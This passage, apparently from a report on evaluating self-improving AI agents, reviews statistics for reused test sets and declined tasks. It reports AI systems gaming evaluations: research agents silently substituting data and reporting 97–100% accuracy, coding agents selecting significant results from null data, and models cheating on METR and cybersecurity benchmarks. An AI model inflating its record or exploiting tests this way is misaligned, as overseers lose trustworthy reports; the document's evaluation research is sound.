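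The study is good evidence that self-scores can stay high while performance is poor, but weaker evidence that only a hidden outside check can prevent the damage.

### Research systems that choose their benchmarks

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested whether automated research systems choose easy benchmarks. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that plan experiments, run them and write papers about the results.

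Luo and colleagues invented a task so that systems could not choose a familiar benchmark simply because it was popular. In this task, a program has to decide whether a string of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule. They built 20 datasets of equal size and increasing difficulty, gave them random five-letter names and shuffled the list for every run. They asked each system to choose four of the 20, running it 1,000 times with a "state-of-the-art" score for each dataset and 1,000 times without. The scores were lower for harder datasets.

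Agent Laboratory chose datasets without regard to difficulty. It chose datasets in 945 of the runs where it had scores, and took the first four on the list in 82.4% of those, compared with 79.6% when it had no scores. The AI Scientist v2 chose fairly evenly when it had no scores, but favoured easy datasets when it had them.

| Share of choices | Easy | Moderate | Standard | Hard | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
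| Without listed scores | 18.0% | 17.9% | 22.6% | 18.2% | 23.3% |
| With listed scores | 47.1% | 16.4% | 11.5% | 9.0% | 15.9% |

A shift of this size could noticeably inflate a result. Suppose a method gets 90% right on the easy datasets and ten points less on each harder group, down to 50%. Its average over all five groups is 70%, but it would be 77% with the choices in the last row.

The experiment does not show a system favouring tasks that it knows it does well on. The AI Scientist v2 chose datasets before running anything, and because their names were random, it could tell them apart only by their listed scores. A high listed score is also harder to beat, so choosing easy datasets raises a method's accuracy without necessarily making it look better than earlier methods. Only 350 of the 1,000 plans written with scores named any datasets.

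Larger overstatements appeared in an experiment on data leakage. Luo and colleagues flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so a method with no access to the flipped labels should get at most about 80% or 70% right. Neither system peeked at the test labels in its 20 runs. But in five runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the supplied data or generated its own, and in four of those it reported accuracies of 97% to 100%, which is 20 to 30 points above the limit. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs, with little effect on its scores. Its papers disclosed neither substitution, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes omitted theirs too. Luo and colleagues think the systems' internal feedback favours quick experiments with high scores.

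The researchers found no sign that the systems favored accuracy measures that made their results look better. When the researchers supplied two equally valid measures and corrupted the data so that results looked worse on one of them, Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which measure came first in the instructions. The AI Scientist v2 often reported both or used a different measure.

Luo and colleagues also tested which results the systems carry forward. They gave each system five finished experiments whose ranking was the same on training, validation and test data. They then reversed only the test scores, so the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A system that ignored test scores would make the same choice both times.

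| System | Experiment chosen | Original test scores | Reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Best on training and validation data | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | Worst on training and validation data | 0.0% | 49.0% |

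Both systems therefore use test results to decide what to pursue or report. Researchers normally save the test data for a single final check, because the best of several test scores is partly luck. The experiment didn't measure how much using test results this way raised the scores in the finished papers. The reversed scores were also artificial, and a careful human might hesitate over an experiment that did well in validation and badly on the test.

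Readers of a finished paper would have trouble spotting any of these problems. Luo and colleagues gave a language model a set of projects, half of which contained a given flaw, and asked it whether each project had the flaw. It was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, about the same as guessing, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. Even with the logs and code, it wrongly flagged 42% of the sound projects for inappropriate benchmark choices. The study covered only two systems, running on language models that are now old.

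### Scores that developers choose to publish

Chatbot Arena is a website where users enter a prompt, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on two million of these comparisons and found that some developers could test many unreleased variants and publish only the best one's score. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing its Llama 4 models.

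The expected gain from keeping the best of $N$ scores is roughly

$$e_N \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{real}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{luck}}^2}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{real}}$ is the spread in quality between variants, $\sigma_{\text{luck}}$ is the random error in each score, and $e_N$ is about 1.5 for ten variants, 1.9 for 20 and 2.2 for 50. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain but reported it inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. The first figure needs a total spread of about 65 points and the second a spread of about 27.

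The site's operators dispute both figures. In its response, Arena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says it fades as new votes arrive. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the simulation mixes real differences in quality with luck. Arena's figure is plausible if the gain comes from luck alone. With 3,000 votes, a score has a typical error of about six points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high.

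Singh and colleagues also ran a live test in which two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replies that the margins of error overlap, and a 17-point difference is indeed well within chance. But a developer who could publish only the higher score would still rank above those four models. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

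Choosing a variant that really is better misleads no one if the developer releases it, and new votes will correct a lucky score. But neither helps if the developer uses a different variant for each benchmark, because no single model achieved all the published scores. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that this happened with Llama 4 and that the results were "fudged a little bit".

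Both sides had a stake in the Arena dispute. Several of Singh's co-authors had submitted models to the site for the AI company Cohere, and Arena was defending its own product. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting how many variants a developer can test at once. Arena promised a milder rule. If a developer tests more than ten variants at once, the released model's score stays "provisional" until the model has 2,000 fresh votes.

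Developers can also choose which benchmarks to report. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, measured how much this choice could matter by running 13 forecasting methods on a collection of standard datasets and looking for the datasets that most favoured each method.

| Datasets reported | Methods that could look best | Methods that could rank in the top three |
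|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| 4 | 6 of 13 | 10 of 13 |

Even with six datasets, choosing which ones to use could put ten of the 13 methods in the top three. In *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018), a deliberately pointless method beat a standard one on all 20 datasets chosen to favor it. These results show how much selection could distort a comparison, but they don't measure how often researchers select datasets this way.

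Missing scores are weak evidence of cherry-picking. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no reported scores on the MMLU and MATH-500 tests. The scores may be missing because the strongest models now do so well on these tests that results barely separate them, but cost or marketing could also be the reason. A discrepancy between scores doesn't prove cherry-picking either. Different prompts or settings could explain why outside researchers cited in *GardenBench* (2026) measured 65.22% on MMLU where Google's Gemini paper reported 71.8%.

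The developer studies are relevant to agents because keeping the best of 27 scores inflates the result in the same way whether a marketing team or a self-improving agent does it. But the studies don't show what an agent would choose. Meta's staff had commercial reasons to prefer a high score and could see the results before choosing. An invoice agent may have neither that incentive nor that access, and its habits could raise its record, lower it or leave it unchanged.

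### Evidence on current and deployed agents

The closest evidence on current agents comes from data analysis. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four leading coding agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. A single analysis fixed in advance would give a "statistically significant" result 5% of the time. The agents reported one 54% to 98% of the time, depending on the agent, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. An analyst would have to run about 15 independent analyses and report the best one to reach 54% by chance, and about 41 to reach 88%.

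Gunsilius and colleagues measure the selection by resetting the agent and running it again on parts of the data. They compute

$$\lambda = \frac{P(\text{agent picks this analysis} \mid \text{the analysis looks favourable})}{P(\text{agent picks this analysis})}$$

and multiply the reported p-value by $\lambda$. An agent that ignores the results has a $\lambda$ of 1. If $\lambda$ is 2.4, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes about 0.07 and is no longer significant at the usual 5% level. In simulations, the correction brought the false findings down to nearly 5%.

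The agents differed in how much the results influenced their choice of analysis. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently used the same analysis. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search but still picked its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

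An agent's instructions also affect which results it reports. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told agents to pick, from several defensible analyses, the result closest to a hypothesis. One agent then supported the hypothesis in 18 of 20 runs, up from two of 20, although its estimates barely changed. A company that asks an agent to show that it is ready for promotion may be giving a similar instruction.

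Both studies concern claims about outside data, not an agent's record of its own work. They show that some current agents select favourable results when the instructions encourage it, but not that agents in live use raise their success rates by turning down hard jobs. The *AEVAL* incident, in which an agent repaired a faulty skill and then reported a 100% pass, happened with a company's real product, but it is a single case. None of the studies here compares a deployed agent's self-chosen record with a random draw from the same work.

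A company could make that comparison cheaply. Suppose the invoice agent declines 150 of 1,000 invoices and gets 94.2% of the rest right. A clerk draws 50 of the declined invoices at random, has the agent process them anyway and checks the results. If it gets 25 right, the estimated success rate for all 1,000 is

$$0.85 \times 94.2\% + 0.15 \times 50\% = 87.6\%$$

so the agent's own record overstated its performance by 6.6 points. With 50 invoices, the typical error of this estimate is about one point.

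## Whether an independent test set stays independent when it is reused

A company that has paid clerks to check a random sample of invoices will want to reuse the sample. Each time the developers change the agent, they can run the new version on the same invoices and keep it if it scores higher. The first comparison is fair because nobody had seen any results when the developers built that version. After that, the developers, or the agent itself, choose changes partly because of how earlier changes scored on those invoices, so the new versions depend on the sample even though it was drawn at random.

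### Three sources of false promotion

Sun and colleagues separate three ways in which a version that is no better can win promotion.

Suppose the developers build eight new versions of the invoice agent, all as good as the incumbent, and run all nine on the same 200 invoices. The scores will still differ by chance. Nearly nine times in ten, at least one new version will outscore the incumbent, and the highest of the eight new scores will be about 2.7 points above the incumbent's on average.

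If a test wrongly passes a useless version 5% of the time, testing one useless version in each of 20 rounds gives about a 64% chance of promoting at least one of them.

*Adapting to past results.* Suppose a developer is building a system to detect duplicate invoices, and half of the 2,000 test invoices are duplicates. The developer writes 400 arbitrary rules based on digits in the invoice number and submits each one for scoring. About 200 score above 50% by luck, and the developer combines those by majority vote. The combined rule scores about 60% on the test invoices but will still be right only half the time on new ones.

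Using fresh invoices in every round would not remove the first two problems, but standard corrections handle them by adjusting for the number of tests. The best known, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by that number. The combined rule would still pass, because its score is nine standard errors above 50%, which is significant even when 5% is divided by 401. The correction fails here because it assumes that nobody used the test invoices to build the rule, but the developer used them to build this one.

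### Limiting what the proposer learns

The developer in this example needed to know which of the 400 rules had scored above 50%. Two remedies from 2015 restrict that information. The *reusable holdout*, by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, adds random noise to its answers about a reserved data set, which masks the peculiarities of individual examples. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), methods of this kind support quadratically more queries than ordinary reuse in the worst case. The *Ladder*, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed for competition leaderboards, releases a new score only when an entry clearly beats the previous best. Only about seven of the 400 arbitrary rules would set a new best, so the developer would learn very little about the rest.

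Restricting feedback makes it possible to count the different sets of answers the proposer could receive. Ten yes-or-no answers, for example, can form at most 1,024 sequences. If everything else about the proposer is fixed, each sequence leads to one next version, so a guarantee that covers all of these versions covers the one the proposer builds.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, apply this argument to a simplified Ladder that reveals only whether a model beat the best so far. With $n$ test examples and at most $T$ attempts, the measured error of the $j$-th model to set a new best is within

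$$\varepsilon_j = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N_j/\delta_j)}{2n}}, \qquad N_j = \binom{T-1}{j-1}$$

of its true error. Here $N_j$ is the number of possible answer sequences and $\delta_j$ is the share of the permitted error rate assigned to that model. With 5,000 examples, 50 attempts, at most seven new bests and 95% confidence overall, the margin grows from 2.4 points for the first model to 4.7 for the seventh. There are about 14 million possible sequences by then, but the margin only doubles because it depends on the square root of a logarithm.

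### PACE and its guarantee for each candidate

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) proposes Paired Anytime-valid Commit Evaluation, a test to run when a self-improving agent decides whether to keep a change. The test works like a betting game.

1. Run the candidate and the incumbent on the same task. If both succeed or both fail, move on to the next task.
2. Start with a wealth of 1. At each disagreement, bet half the current wealth on the candidate. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and a loss halves it.
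3. Accept the candidate once the wealth reaches 20. If the tasks run out first, keep the incumbent.

Eight straight wins are enough to reach 20, since $1.5^8$ is about 25.6. If the candidate loses once, it needs ten wins. When the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the bets are fair at best, and Ville's inequality caps the chance of ever reaching 20 at one in 20. The evaluator can therefore check the result after every task and stop early, which an ordinary fixed-size test does not allow.

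The size of the bet affects which improvements the test can detect. If half the wealth is bet on each disagreement, the wealth tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than about 63% of them. If a better candidate wins 60%, the wealth may never reach 20, however many tasks are available.

The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately. If an agent tests 60 useless candidates, PACE permits up to three false promotions on average. The proof also requires that a useless candidate have at most an even chance of winning each disagreement. This condition can fail if earlier results on the same tasks shaped the candidate. ZayxShawn calls this reuse "an empirical matter" and offers no guarantee for it.

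In the experiments, small language models edited their own instructions using 40 reused tasks. When no real improvement was available, keeping every change that scored higher meant accepting 13 to 21 changes per run. A separate check on 120 tasks classified 72% to 100% of these changes as false. PACE accepted fewer than one change per run. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of tasks did almost as well, so the results support paired testing more than PACE. The results also come from only three to five runs per setting.

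### REUSE

REUSE (Risk-controlled Evaluation Under Sequential Evolution), which Sun and colleagues published in September 2026, is designed to control all three sources of error over a whole run. It guarantees that, with at least 95% probability, every version it promotes is better on the task population than the version it replaces, provided two assumptions hold.

- The test set is a random sample from the task population and meets the independence condition described earlier.
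- The proposer learns nothing from the test set except which candidate, if any, won promotion in each round. It sees no scores, failed tasks or near misses, though it can use separate development data freely.

REUSE compares a candidate with the incumbent using a *paired sign test*. Let $n_+$ be the number of tasks where only the candidate succeeds, $n_-$ the number where only the incumbent succeeds, and $M$ their total. If the candidate is no better, it wins each disagreement with a probability of at most one half. The chance of a result this good is then at most

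$$\pi = P\big(\text{Binomial}(M, \tfrac12) \ge n_+\big)$$

REUSE promotes a candidate only if $\pi$ is below a limit that allows for every comparison that could have arisen. At round $t$, after $p$ promotions and with $K$ candidates per round, each comparison receives an error budget of

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}\,K^{p+1}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted error rate for the whole run. Take round 10 after two promotions, with eight candidates and $\alpha = 0.05$.

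| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Share of the budget for round 10 | 1/110 |
| Share for histories with two promotions | 1/12 |
| Ways to place two promotions in nine earlier rounds | 36 |
| Ways to choose the two promoted candidates | 8 × 8 = 64 |
| Candidates in the current round | 8 |

There are 36 × 64 = 2,304 possible histories, and each leads to its own incumbent and eight new candidates, giving 18,432 possible comparisons. The budget for each is

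$$\frac{0.05}{110 \times 12 \times 18{,}432} \approx 2 \times 10^{-9}$$

The shares for all possible rounds add up to one, as do the shares for all possible numbers of promotions. The run can therefore continue indefinitely without exceeding the 5% limit.

Such a small budget requires strong evidence. If $d$ is the share of tasks on which the two versions disagree and $n$ is the number of test tasks, the smallest gain the test can reliably detect is roughly

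$$\Delta_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{2d\,\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.05 \times 20.7}{2{,}000}} \approx 0.032$$

for 2,000 tasks and 5% disagreement, or 3.2 percentage points. This is an approximate threshold, and REUSE would still reject a candidate with exactly that gain about three times in ten. In the first round, the threshold would be 1.9 points.

If the two versions disagree on exactly 100 of the 2,000 tasks, the required results are as follows.

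| Rule | Wins needed out of 100 | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| One test at the 5% level | 59 | 0.9 points |
| Bonferroni correction for 1,600 tests | 71 | 2.1 points |
| REUSE at round 10, after two promotions | 80 | 3.0 points |

REUSE uses half the error budget for the sign test and half to calculate a lower limit on the size of the gain, which is why the formula contains $2/\delta_{t,p}$.

The invoice agent would need a larger improvement because two runs of the same version disagree on about 15% of invoices, which raises the threshold at round 10 to about 5.5 points. Choosing one candidate on development data before using the test set lowers the threshold, because the formula then uses $K = 1$. In the example with 5% disagreement, the threshold falls from 3.2 to 2.7 points.

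Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of similar rules, a proposer can cause a false promotion with near certainty if the threshold rises too slowly. The proof resembles the duplicate-invoice example. The proposer learns from promotions which small changes the test set happens to favour, then combines them into a candidate that is actually no better.

### The experiment with 200 rounds

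Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on Covertype, a public data set for predicting forest type from map measurements. In each of 200 rounds, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, proposed up to eight changes to a standard prediction program, such as a different learning rate or set of input columns. The researchers ran every method 30 times with a reused test set of 2,000 examples and 30 times with one of 10,000. They measured the true gain on a separate set of 50,000 examples.

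Five of the methods promoted the highest-scoring candidate if it beat the incumbent. One of these, best-of-eight, always edited the incumbent, while the other four imitated the search procedures of published self-improving systems. The "PACE-style" method used an ordinary paired test at the 5% level without PACE's betting rule, and the "Bonferroni-style" method divided that 5% by 1,600, the total number of possible comparisons.

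| Method | False / all promotions, 2,000 examples | True gain (points) | False / all promotions, 10,000 examples | True gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-eight | 75 / 390 | 7.04 | 71 / 426 | 7.19 |
| SICA-style | 72 / 370 | 6.36 | 62 / 376 | 6.56 |
| DGM-style | 34 / 193 | 3.89 | 18 / 217 | 4.03 |
| Elite | 89 / 429 | 6.72 | 59 / 410 | 6.85 |
| Niche-elite | 71 / 370 | 6.46 | 44 / 373 | 6.37 |
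| PACE-style | 4 / 193 | 6.45 | 3 / 243 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni-style | 0 / 38 | 2.35 | 0 / 194 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 / 97 | 7.02 | 0 / 177 | 7.19 |

Without a statistical test, 8% to 21% of promotions were false. REUSE made no false promotions, and neither did the Bonferroni-style method, which ignores adaptation. The experiment therefore doesn't show that adaptation caused the false promotions, or that counting decision histories was necessary to prevent them.

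REUSE achieved a much larger gain than the Bonferroni-style method with 2,000 examples, but much of its advantage probably came from screening, which the other methods could have used too. It screened its changes on 20,000 development examples and submitted only a few to the test set, about four per run in a follow-up experiment. The other methods tested every candidate they generated. When Sun and colleagues made REUSE test one candidate in every round, its average number of promotions per run fell from 3.2 to 1.0 with 2,000 examples and from 5.9 to 3.3 with 10,000.

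The reserved test still caught errors when the screening was weak. In another follow-up, Sun and colleagues cut the development set to 500 examples and loosened the screen. REUSE promoted 47 candidates over ten runs and rejected all nine that were no better than the incumbent. The same procedure without the reserved test made six false promotions.

False promotions did little lasting harm in this experiment. Best-of-eight finished with the same true gain as REUSE, and its worst single promotion lost 0.89 points. Later rounds could repair the damage because the search continued. A false promotion could do more harm if it also ended human review of the agent's work.

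The experiment used one table of data and a small model that adjusted settings, so it is weak evidence about agents that carry out long tasks. The researchers also got their independent test set by randomly splitting existing data, whereas a company would have to secure one and keep its contents from reaching the proposer. The guarantee also doesn't mean that a promoted version is good enough to work alone. An invoice agent that improves from 80% to 84% and then to 87% qualifies for promotion both times but still misses the 90% standard.

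### How much benchmarks overfit in practice

Researchers have reused public benchmarks for years, often with full scores visible, and found less overfitting than the theory permits. Bertran and colleagues summarise two large studies from 2019. In one, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two widely used image collections. Models were less accurate on the new images, but improvements on the old test sets mostly carried over to the new ones. In the other, Roelofs and colleagues compared public and final rankings in more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle and found little substantial overfitting. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), which discusses the same competitions, applies the finding specifically to classification tasks.

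One explanation is that competing models make similar predictions, so a thousand submissions provide far fewer than a thousand independent chances to score well by luck. Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, that successful methods are simple enough to describe in a few words. They had agents based on Claude Opus develop models for eight data sets, including images, text and census records. The agents saw their scores on a reused validation set but not its examples. Some searches ran for several hundred attempts, yet scores on the validation set and a hidden set stayed close throughout.

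A language model then compressed each successful method into a note of at most 32 tokens, roughly a line of text. A fresh agent given only the note and the training data came within 5% of the original model's validation score in 38 of 41 cases. A note that short can hold little detail about individual validation examples, so most of the improvement must have come from the general method.

The same agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples, told them to maximise the score "at all costs", and made some data sets smaller or noisier. The validation score then exceeded the hidden score by more than 10% in 38 of 102 cases, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. In all 38, fresh agents working from short notes failed to reproduce the inflated result. This check also flagged six of the other 64 cases.

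These findings are consistent with the false promotions in Sun and colleagues' experiment. With 2,000 examples, best-of-eight's final test score overstated its true gain by only 0.43 points, although 19% of its promotions were false. A few large improvements can keep the overall score informative even when many small changes are promoted by chance. Studies of benchmark overfitting mostly measure the overall score, whereas a promotion rule is applied to each change.

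The reassuring results don't extend to a company with a few hundred checked tasks, because Bertran and colleagues' validation sets contained at least 5,000 examples. Increasing the test set from 200 invoices to 5,000 would reduce the apparent advantage of the best of eight identical agents over the incumbent from 2.7 points to about 0.5.

Many studies of self-improving systems don't report the evidence needed to measure overfitting. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) examined 90 such studies and found that 60% reported results on tasks that weren't used to select changes. In a random sample that a person coded independently, the share was 45%.

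### Fresh tasks, sealed reuse and richer feedback

A company can avoid adaptation to old test tasks by drawing new ones for every round. ZayxShawn objects that self-improving agents rarely have a steady supply of fresh, labelled tasks. Reusing a sealed set requires less labelling, but the stricter threshold means each version must run on more tasks.

The REUSE formula allows a rough comparison. Suppose the company wants to detect a gain of 3.2 points in any of ten rounds, with eight candidates per round, 5% disagreement and at most two promotions before the last round. With fresh tasks, the company doesn't need to count histories, but it must still correct for several candidates and repeated rounds.

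| Method | Checked tasks needed | Agent runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh tasks in every round | 8,700 | 79,000 |
| One sealed set, promotion decisions only | 2,000 | 162,000 |
| One sealed set, plus one score per round | 6,000 | 486,000 |

At $0.45 per run, as in the earlier SWE-bench example, sealed reuse is cheaper than fresh tasks only when preparing and checking a task costs more than about $5.60. Expert-graded tasks will usually cost more than that, but tasks with automatic answers may not. Most of the runs come from testing eight candidates, so choosing one on development data first would make either method cheaper.

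The last row assumes the proposer sees one score per round, rounded to a whole percentage. Nine earlier scores could form about $10^{18}$ different sequences, and the error budget has to cover them all. This is a worst-case calculation, and a proposer that isn't trying to exploit the scores would probably do less damage. Sun and colleagues suggest extending REUSE to rounded scores but have not yet done so.

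Hiding the scores may do little harm to agents' performance. On all eight data sets in Bertran and colleagues' experiments, agents that learned only whether they had beaten the previous best did as well as or slightly better than agents that saw full scores. Guo and colleagues' agents also did worse on average when they could see the audit scores, though that experiment was too small to be conclusive. A proposer needs examples of failure to learn from, but these can come from development tasks that don't count towards promotion. The company can also replace the sealed set on a schedule, which restarts the count of possible histories.

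Testing can still require too much computation. In *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, Sengupta (2026) designed a coding agent whose self-modifications must pass statistical tests that share one error budget. Sengupta left the test for changes to the agent's instructions and tools out of the live coding trials because it took too long to run.

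## Influence that remains after a random draw

Random draws and sealed test sets stop an agent from choosing its tasks or learning the answers, but what happens after the draw can still distort the score. The agent may decline a task, leave it unfinished, or work differently because it recognises a test. The score also depends on how people decide whether a failed task was eligible and what to do with runs in which the agent broke the rules.

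### Disputes over eligibility

Suppose an evaluator draws 300 invoices and the agent gets 264 right, or 88.0%, which is below the company's 90% standard. The developers review the 36 failures and argue that ten fall outside the written rule, perhaps because the documents were payment reminders and not invoices. If the evaluator removes those ten, the rate becomes 264 out of 290, or 91.0%, which meets the standard. The developers may be right about all ten, but nobody has checked whether any of the 264 successes also fall outside the rule, so the review could only raise the score.

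To avoid this, someone who can't see the results should decide which of the 300 documents are eligible, preferably before the agent runs. If a dispute comes up later, the evaluator can report the rate with and without the disputed tasks. If the promotion depends on which figure is used, the company should clarify the rule and draw a new sample.

An exclusion made in advance is fairer, but it still narrows what the results cover. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimated how often OpenAI's models misbehave in ChatGPT by sampling uniformly from eligible user messages. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with file attachments, among others, and they say their estimates best represent the remaining traffic. Most of an invoice agent's work would be excluded, since invoices usually arrive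 as attachments.

### Declined and unfinished tasks

The safest rule is to count every drawn task in the score. Suppose the evaluator draws 300 eligible invoices, and the agent declines 30 and gets 262 of the other 270 right. Its developers report 262 out of 270, or 97.0%.

Nobody knows how the agent would have done on the other 30. If it had got them all wrong, its rate would be 262 out of 300, or 87.3%. If it had got them all right, it would be 292 out of 300, or 97.3%. In general, if a share $m$ of the drawn tasks has no result and the agent gets a share $p$ of the rest right, then

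$$(1-m)\,p \;\le\; \text{success rate} \;\le\; (1-m)\,p + m$$

The reported 97.0% is almost at the top of this range, because it amounts to assuming the agent would have got 29 of the 30 declined invoices right. The range is as wide as the share of missing results, here ten points, so drawing more invoices doesn't narrow it if the agent keeps declining one in ten.

These limits describe only the 300 drawn invoices, so the company must also allow for sampling error. The exact bound used earlier gives a lower limit of about 94.7% for 262 successes in 270 attempts. Counting the declined invoices as failures lowers it to about 84%. For a sample of 300 to support a 90% success rate, wrong answers and declined invoices together can total at most 21. With eight wrong answers, the agent could decline at most 13.

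If the range is too wide to base a decision on, the evaluator can require the agent to process the declined invoices, or a random sample of them, for the test only.

Unfinished tasks need the same treatment, except when a fault unrelated to the agent, such as a server crash, occurs during the run. The evaluator can then repeat the task, provided that a log the agent can't edit records the fault and the same rule applies to runs that succeeded. If the evaluator repeats only failed runs, a hard invoice with a 50% chance of success gets a second attempt whenever the first fails, so it passes 75% of the time.

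### When the agent may decline work after promotion

Counting a declined task as a failure is too strict if the agent may also decline it in live use. If a clerk will still handle the doubtful invoices after the promotion, 97.0% is the right estimate of the agent's success on the invoices it accepts.

For this, the company must freeze the rule for declining tasks before the test and use the same rule afterwards, as *READY or Not* does with its cut-off for human review. It must also report *coverage*, the share of tasks the agent accepted, which here is 270 out of 300, or 90%. Without this figure, an agent that accepted only the 50 easiest invoices could look better than one that accepted most of them. The 87.3% from the previous calculation is also useful because it is the share of all invoices that the agent both accepted and got right.

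Most agents can be made more or less cautious. Suppose the agent gives each invoice a confidence score and accepts those above a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off raises coverage but usually also raises the *risk*, meaning the error rate among accepted tasks. A risk–coverage curve plots one against the other. To draw it, the evaluator has the agent process every drawn invoice, sorts the results by confidence and calculates the error rate at each possible cut-off. The 300 invoices might give these points, assuming that the agent gets 15 of the 30 doubtful invoices wrong when it has to process them:

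| Invoices accepted | Coverage | Errors | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50% | 1 | 0.7% |
| 210 | 70% | 3 | 1.4% |
| 270 | 90% | 8 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 100% | 23 | 7.7% |

If the confidence scores were useless, the risk would stay near 7.7% at every level of coverage. A steeper curve means the agent is better at identifying the invoices it would get wrong.

Comparing versions' error rates at different coverage is a common mistake that the curve prevents. Suppose the incumbent has a 3.0% error rate at 90% coverage and the candidate has 2.0% at 70%. The candidate's rate is lower only because it accepts fewer invoices, since the incumbent's would be 1.4% at 70% coverage. A fair comparison uses the same coverage for both versions, or assigns a cost to each error and each invoice sent to a clerk.

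The company should choose the cut-off using development data, not the 300 results that it uses to certify the agent. It can then use those results to test claims about the success rate on accepted invoices and about coverage. With 270 invoices accepted and 262 of them right, the lower limits are about 94.7% for success and about 86.7% for coverage, each at 95% confidence. After the promotion, the company should keep tracking coverage, since a fall would mean that the agent is leaving more work to the clerk.

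### Runs thrown out for cheating

Evaluators may also have results but disagree about which ones to use. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds half the time. The model often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

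| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The first row shows the result from its standard method. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a time horizon this high, which helps explain the very wide interval in the second row.

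How an evaluator scores cheating runs can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that would each take a person 20 hours. It solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on six. Its success rate is 20% if the cheating runs count as failures, 50% if the evaluator discards them and 80% if they count as successes. The time horizon would therefore be below 20 hours in the first case, about 20 hours in the second and above 20 hours in the third.

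Honest ability can be bounded when a model cheats in much the same way as when it declines tasks. A run with cheating doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a failure gives a low estimate of honest ability, and counting it as a success gives a high one. Discarding it requires assuming that the model would have done about as well on the discarded tasks as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly on tasks that are hard for it.

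Counting cheating as failure is cautious when deciding on a promotion, because a company can't rely on an agent that only appears to have done the work. It can be incautious when the evaluator wants to know whether a model is dangerously capable. METR therefore used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, rather than the 11.3-hour figure, to judge that the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its competitors.

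Cheating can change results substantially on other benchmarks too. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without instructions against cheating, the average pass rate was 41.5%, or 26.1% if passes that involved cheating didn't count. Stricter instructions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more under some instructions.

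Hamin and Edelman, at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had earlier found much lower rates of cheating in their centre's test records. On two benchmarks, each type of cheating they found produced successful results in 0.1% to 0.3% of runs, and on a third the figure was 4.8%. These figures are minimums because the search tool could miss cases. The equivalent figure in Kouremetis's test is 15.4% of runs, the difference between the two pass rates. The models and tasks differed, so a low rate found elsewhere may not apply to a new agent.

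### Rules for classifying a run

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests that evaluators can find and discard runs that break the rules if such runs are rare. If they are common, it suggests building the check into the scoring, so that a violation automatically counts as a failure. For a promotion benchmark, automatic failure is better in both cases, because the company then doesn't have to decide, after seeing the results, what counts as rare.

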